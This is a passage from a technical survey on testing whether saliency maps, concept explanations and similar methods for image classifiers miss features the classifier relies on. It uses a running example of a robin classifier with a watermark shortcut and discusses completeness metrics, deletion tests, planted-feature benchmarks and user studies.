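Comparing predictions with the classifier's own labels is better, but helps only a little with rare features. If 2% of images have a watermark, a list of features that omits the watermark still matches the classifier on at least 98% of images, since it can go wrong only on those with a watermark. If guessing would match 50% of the time, the list scores at least 0.96. If every watermark is on a picture of a robin, it scores a perfect 1.

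*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives a formula that explains this. For one concept $c$ that is either present ($+1$) or absent ($-1$), and a classifier $f$ whose two labels are also $+1$ and $-1$, the main term of the completeness score is

$$\frac12 + \frac12 \sum_{\ell = \pm 1} \Pr(c=\ell)\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid c=\ell]\,\big| .$$

The score weights each value of the concept by how often it occurs. The watermark determines the label of every image it appears in, but if it appears in 2% of images and the others are evenly split between the labels, it scores 0.51, compared with 0.50 for a useless concept. A concept that is present in half the images and matches the label in three quarters of them all scores 0.75.

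The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of test images. If each of the 32 kinds of image has equal weight, the best possible predictions from the breast, beak and feeder are right for only 22, the same number as always answering "robin". A low score shows that something is missing, as long as the test images include watermarks without birds. But a high score on ordinary photographs shows only that the missing features seldom decide the label there. The single-class version of the score is further limited because it uses only images whose correct label is that class, which would exclude a watermarked bus.

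A good score also doesn't prove that the classifier uses the listed features. If leaves appeared in every picture of a robin and nowhere else, a list of only leaves would predict every label, even if the classifier ignored them.

Yeh and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they could count the missing features. They trained a network on pictures containing up to 15 shapes, of which only five affected the correct answers, and then used several methods to extract five concepts each. Twenty people looked at the image patches closest to each concept and said which shape the patches had in common. With Yeh and colleagues' own method, which searches for concepts that raise the completeness score, people identified all five relevant shapes. They identified an average of 3.9 with principal component analysis and 3.0 with ACE, an earlier method that clusters pieces of images. However, each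 shape appeared in about half the pictures, so the experiment didn't test for rare features, which are the easiest to miss.

Multi-dimensional concept discovery, which Johanna Vielhaben and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures what its concepts leave out. A concept can span several directions, and the directions that belong to no concept form a remainder. The contributions of the concepts and the remainder add up to the class score. A large remainder indicates that the concepts are not enough to explain the score for that image. The remainder can still be small when the concepts omit a feature the classifier uses, such as a watermark, because that feature adds nothing to the remainder on an image without it.

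### Removing or keeping what the explanation marks

A *deletion* test of a saliency map removes pixels from the image in the map's order of importance and records the class probability after each step. An *insertion* test adds them to a blank image in the same order. If the map is good, the probability should fall early in the deletion test and rise early in the insertion test. The area under each probability curve is the map's score for that test.

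If deleting everything the map marks as important doesn't change the label, something the map didn't mark must be supporting the label. But once the label has changed, the deletion test can't reveal further omissions. On image Z, inserting the watermark immediately restores the full score, and deleting the watermark and the breast reduces it to 0. A map that ranks these two features first therefore gets the best possible grade in both the insertion and deletion tests, whether or not it marks the beak and feeder.

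Repeated features cause a related problem. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, point out that a network can still detect a tyre after one of a car's four tyres is masked, so a fair deletion test has to remove all four. Both tests also use only the order of the pixels, so they can't detect exaggerated importances. In an example from Li and colleagues, one map gives three features importances of 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 1, 1.1 and 100, but both maps get the same grades.

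Partly blank pictures are also unlike anything in the training data. To avoid this problem, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed *remove and retrain*, or ROAR, in 2019. Researchers mask the most important pixels, according to the map, in every training and test picture, then train a new network on the masked pictures and measure its accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the map identified useful pixels.

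Li and colleagues show that the masks can spoil this test. They made two versions of CIFAR-10, altering 70% of the pixels in every picture. The first version covered a circle in the centre, where the object usually is. The second covered the centre and a small area at the edge, whose position depended on the class. Both removed most of the object, but the retrained network's accuracy was roughly 60% on the first version and 88% on the second, where it had learned to identify the class from the mask's position.

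A more basic objection to using ROAR to find omissions is that it measures how much information is left in the pictures, not how much of it the original classifier used. Allen-Zhu and Li's model predicts that a network may learn only the wheels of cars and ignore the headlights. If someone masks the wheels and retrains, the new network can learn the headlights, and its accuracy stays high. The original network's map would then seem to have missed something, although that network never used headlights.

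### Paired measures of soundness and completeness

A test that rewards a map only for preserving the label can also reward a map that justifies a wrong label. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* with a picture of a bird, for which the network gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. They chose and ranked pixels from the picture so that the network gave "frog" a probability of 0.71, averaged over different numbers of visible pixels. The pattern of grey around the visible pixels also carried information. A method that can justify both "bird" and "frog" for the same picture provides little support for "bird".

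They borrow two terms from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it can't prove a false one. Let $f(x,a)$ be the probability the network gives to label $a$ for the full image, and let $g(x,a)$ be the average probability in the insertion test, using the map made for that label. Apart from small thresholds for very unlikely labels,

$$\text{completeness} = \min\!\Big(\frac{g(x,a)}{f(x,a)},\,1\Big), \qquad \text{soundness} = \min\!\Big(\frac{f(x,a)}{g(x,a)},\,1\Big).$$

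For one photograph, the network gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. A map with little smoothing raised the average probability of "desk" to 0.70, which counts as perfect completeness. But the corresponding map for "desktop computer" reached 0.29, more than twice the network's probability for the full photograph, so soundness was only 0.44. Stronger smoothing lowered completeness to 0.97 and raised soundness to 0.89.

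The table gives averages over 1,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, counting only the worst label for each photograph. The classifier was a ResNet-50.

| Map | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient multiplied by the pixel values | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Gupta and colleagues, strong smoothing | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gupta and colleagues, weak smoothing | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Random numbers | 0.38 | 0.69 |
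| A soft spot in the centre of every picture | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The last row is a reason to be cautious about completeness scores. A spot that depends on neither the classifier nor the photograph had higher completeness than four of the five earlier methods in the comparison, presumably because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Completeness here measures how well the marked pixels support the label, so it is closer to sufficiency than to feature coverage. For example, a map of image Z that marked only the watermark would be perfectly complete in this sense.

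Li and colleagues define the same two words in a way that comes much closer to the question of omissions. Let $I$ be the set of features that the network uses and $A$ the set that the map marks. Let $\varphi(F)$ be the predictive information in feature $F$, and $\eta(F)$ the importance that the map gives it. Then

$$\text{soundness} = \frac{\sum_{F \in A \cap I} \eta(F)}{\sum_{F \in A} \eta(F)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_{F \in A \cap I} \varphi(F)}{\sum_{F \in I} \varphi(F)} .$$

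Soundness is the share of a map's marking that falls on features the network uses. Completeness is the share of the network's information that the map covers, so it is a weighted form of feature coverage for one image. If we measure the information in each feature by its Shapley value for image Z, a map that marks the watermark and the breast has a completeness of 10/12, although it covers only two of the four decision features.

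Nobody can calculate this for a real network, because $I$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. Li and colleagues instead compare maps by removing every pixel whose importance exceeds a threshold, filling the gaps with values estimated from neighbouring pixels, and measuring how far the classifier's accuracy drops over the whole dataset. The map that causes the larger drop counts as more complete. This procedure uses the size of the importance values, so it can distinguish maps that rank the pixels in almost the same order. They checked it on points with 200 coordinates, each labelled by the sign of the sum of its coordinates, where they knew the correct attributions. When they added false attributions or removed true ones, the measures changed as intended.

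That check doesn't cover redundant features. On image Z, removing the watermark and breast lowers the score from 1 to 0, and so does removing all four decision features, so the test can't show which map is more complete. The comparison also assumes that if a classifier does worse with one set of pixels than with another, the first set contains less information. Li and colleagues conjecture that this holds for fully trained networks. Kelly and Chockler's ladybug, whose label changed to "eft" when more of the photograph became visible, is a counterexample for a single image, although such cases may matter less in an average over thousands of images.

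### Classifiers with planted features

Researchers who have no list of the features a classifier uses can instead decide in advance what it will learn. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) altered the training data so that a planted feature determined the label, then checked whether explanations pointed to it. They tested three kinds of explanation, including saliency maps, and found several deficiencies. Bilodeau and colleagues extend their impossibility theorem to the search for spurious features, so experiments like these are needed because theory alone does not guarantee that the usual attributions will find such features.

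Stephen Casper and colleagues (2023) planted hidden triggers, which are patterns that make a network assign a class chosen by an attacker. They ran 16 attribution methods on pictures that contained a trigger and measured the average difference between each method's map and a mask of the trigger's true position. Most methods usually did better than an edge detector, but only one, the occlusion method from 2013, consistently did better than a blank map.

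This result sounds worse than it is, because a map can show the trigger clearly and still have a higher error than a blank map. Suppose the trigger covers 2% of the picture. A blank map then has an average error of 0.02. A map that marks the trigger perfectly, but has faint values averaging 0.05 everywhere else, has an error of about 0.049. In another respect, however, the test was easy, because every picture contained the trigger, so a map always had something to mark.

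An engineer usually doesn't know what to look for, so a method that passes a test in which the examiner does know can still be of little help in practice. Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to rely on planted shortcuts and tested whether explanations would reveal a shortcut to someone who didn't suspect it. Saliency maps, concept methods and lists of influential training images were all ineffective, especially when the shortcut, such as a blurred background, had no obvious visible form. Attributions also sometimes suggested a shortcut that the classifier did not use.

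Computer graphics allow cleaner experiments than photographs. FunnyBirds, a dataset that Robin Hesse and colleagues released in 2023, consists of rendered cartoon-like birds assembled from interchangeable parts. Researchers can render the same bird without its beak, whereas in a photograph they would have to cover the beak with a grey patch. They can then measure how much each part matters to the classifier and compare that with the importance an explanation gives it.

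More recently, researchers have used language models to look for decision features automatically. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent, built on a multimodal language model, that proposes attributes a classifier may rely on, runs experiments to test them, and revises its conclusions when the results don't fit. The researchers tested it on 130 object recognition models, each built to depend on a particular attribute, with 18 types of dependence in all. The agent did consistently better than versions that couldn't review their own findings.

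An agent like this can test images other than the one being explained, which helps it find features the explanation leaves out. For example, it could try a watermark on a bus. But each model has only one planted dependence, so an agent that finds it gets full credit. The test therefore doesn't show whether the agent would keep looking after finding the first feature of a class that has four decision features.

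### Whether planted features resemble learned ones

Software testers sometimes insert known errors into a program to estimate how many real ones their search has missed. Planting known features in a classifier can similarly show how many features an explanation leaves out. If a method finds 9 of 10 planted features and 18 others, it has presumably found about 90% of the unplanted features too, so the classifier has about 20 of them and about two are still unknown. This estimate is reliable only if the planted features are as hard to find as the others.

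Li and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. They planted features in CIFAR-100, using small square watermarks in one version and stripes that encoded the class number in another. They also built two deliberately artificial methods, one that favours square patches and one that averages each map over whole rows of the picture. Each method placed over 90% of its attribution on the planted features in the data it was designed for, but 60% or less in the other data. In a deletion-style test, the method for square patches also did best on the watermarked pictures and worst on ordinary ones. A good result may therefore show only that a method suits the shape of the planted feature.

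Redundancy is another difference. Zhou and colleagues design their data so that the classifier has to use the planted feature, and a trigger has to override everything else in the picture. Deleting such a feature changes the label, as deleting the breast does in image A. When one feature can support the label without the other, as in image Z, both are much harder to detect by deleting one at a time. The lack of redundancy may partly explain why occlusion did so well with triggers.

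Researchers could plant redundant features, but they would then have trouble confirming that the classifier uses them all. Nauta and Seifert suggest that if a classifier is almost perfectly accurate on artificial data, one can assume that it follows the intended reasoning. This assumption works for data like Yeh and colleagues' shapes, where the correct labels depend on all five shapes. It fails if two planted features are each enough to determine the label, because a network can then be perfectly accurate while using only one. To find out which features the network uses, the researchers would have to test it on pictures that have each feature without the other.

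People also have to think of the features they plant. The 18 types in the agent benchmark are based on weaknesses that researchers had already found in vision models, which makes them realistic but excludes any that nobody has noticed yet. Tests with planted features are good at showing that a method misses features it should find, but they provide much weaker evidence about how many features remain hidden in a classifier trained on ordinary photographs.

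### People's predictions on new images

Mann links class-level understanding to the ability to judge new cases, which some experiments measure directly. Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that saliency maps helped people notice some of the features a network responded to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger study with 1,150 participants, 723 of whom remained in the analysis. Each participant learned about one classifier with two classes. In each of three sessions, they saw five images with the classifier's labels and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the labels of seven new images without maps. Hiding the maps matters because a map could give away the label without teaching anyone how the classifier works. One comparison group saw only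 images and labels. Another saw maps of visually striking areas, unrelated to the classifier, in case maps of any kind made people pay more attention.

The study had three tasks. One used a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the image background, like the one Ribeiro and colleagues built. Another used leaves from two plant families that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. The last used a ResNet-50's labels for kit foxes and red foxes, which it often confused. The table shows people's accuracy divided by that of the group without maps, so 1.34 means 34% more correct predictions.

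| Maps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM raised average accuracy for huskies and wolves from about 62% to 82%. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also produced statistically significant improvements on that task, as did the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on the leaves. None of the maps helped with the foxes.

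Colin and colleagues found that the maps' deletion scores didn't explain this failure, and that on the other two tasks some of the maps with the best scores were among the least useful to people. Usefulness did correlate with how different the highlighted areas of the two classes looked. This supports Mann's objection to saliency maps, since people who see the ears of both kinds of fox marked still don't know what about the ears matters.

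In the husky experiment, one shortcut, the background, determined most of the classifier's labels, so participants who learned about it predicted those labels much better. A rare feature would barely affect the results of such an experiment. Each participant judged 21 new images. If these were a random sample, a feature in 2% of images would have about a 35% chance of appearing at least once, and a participant who didn't know about it would usually get only one more answer wrong.

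Other researchers have asked people to name the features instead of predicting labels. Colin and colleagues describe an experiment that used synthetic images to control which attributes biased the classifier, then asked participants to identify those attributes. Participants did no better with concept-based explanations than with no explanation. The same was true of *counterfactual* explanations, which show how an image would have to change to get another label. This kind of test is better suited to finding omissions because it counts every attribute equally, even one that rarely decides a label.

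### Output-completeness and reasoning-completeness

An explanation can contain enough information to predict a classifier's outputs without helping people predict them. Nauta and Seifert distinguish two senses of completeness. *Output-completeness* is how fully an explanation accounts for the classifier's outputs, which is close to prediction recovery. *Reasoning-completeness* is how fully it describes the classifier's internal workings, which researchers generally don't try to measure.

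Networks such as ProtoPNet are output-complete by design, but they deliberately leave the encoder's calculations out of the explanation, so they are not reasoning-complete. Nauta and Seifert use the term *human-output-completeness* for the separate question of whether people can use an output-complete explanation.

In HIVE, a user study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2022), participants saw explanations for four possible labels and had to say which one the network had chosen. Nauta and Seifert report that when the network had labelled a picture correctly, people picked its label 43% of the time with ProtoTree's prototypes and 48% of the time with Grad-CAM's heatmaps. When the network had made a mistake, the figures were 33% and 36%. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. So ProtoTree did no better than a heatmap, even though its displayed decision path fully determines its label. Nauta and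 Seifert expect that more accurate displays, and several patches for each prototype instead of one, would improve these results.

Feature coverage lies between the two senses. A list of decision features doesn't have to describe every calculation in the network, but it has to include the watermark even if the watermark rarely changes an output. An explanation can be output-complete for every photograph in a test set and still have low feature coverage.

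### Trying to refute an explanation

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, argue that people shouldn't accept the most plausible reading of an explanation method's output until they have tested it. They are mainly interested in what scientists infer about the world from a network, such as the signs of a tumour, but their standard also suits claims about the network itself. They say an explanation must be precise enough that one can say what would refute it. They compare this to research on scurvy. The theory that citrus juice prevents scurvy seemed well supported until sailors who drank boiled lemon juice fell ill anyway. The failures ruled out the idea that any citrus juice works, and chemists eventually identified vitamin C as the substance that prevents the disease.

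Many explanations of classifiers don't meet this standard for omissions. The claim that the breast and beak are decision features for "robin" remains correct even after someone discovers that the classifier also uses the watermark. Claiming that the breast, beak and feeder are the *only* decision features is much riskier, because it would be refuted if the classifier labeled a single watermarked bus "robin".

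To decide which experiment is worth running, Boge and Mosig use a measure of explanatory power. For a hypothesis $H$ and a possible result $E$, it is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E) - P(H \mid \text{not } E)}{P(H \mid E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)},$$

given everything already known. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a result is a good test if it has high explanatory power for one hypothesis and its absence has high explanatory power for a rival. Let $H$ be the suspicion that the robin classifier also uses watermarks, and give it an initial probability of 10%. Let $E$ be the result that a watermarked bus gets the label "robin", with a probability of 95% if the suspicion is right and 1% if it is wrong. If $E$ occurs, the probability of $H$ rises to about 91%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 0.6%. The explanatory power is 0.99, so one picture nearly settles the matter. Another photograph like image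 A, which both hypotheses predict equally well, would have an explanatory power of 0.

The experiment can test only for features that someone already suspects, such as watermarks. It can confirm that a suspected feature is missing from an explanation, as the images of bird feeders without hummingbirds did, but ruling out suspected features doesn't prove that the explanation is complete.

For the robin classifier, such a proof is possible. There are 16 combinations of watermark, breast, beak and feeder, and adding or removing the leaves doesn't change the score in any of them, so the four features are the full list. The proof depends on knowing that images differ in only five properties. Nobody has a comparable list for photographs, and there are too many possible sets of pixel values to check them all.

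Testing on random images can still give a statistical guarantee. If an explanation correctly predicts the classifier's label for each of $n$ images chosen at random from some source, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about $3/n$ of the images from that source. With 10,000 images, that is 0.03%. This is a strong result for someone who will use the classifier only on photographs from the same source. The guarantee limits how often a missing feature changes the label, but not how many features are missing, and it does not apply to images from other sources. For example, if none of the 10,000 images shows a watermark without a robin, an explanation that doesn't mention watermarks can still predict every label correctly.
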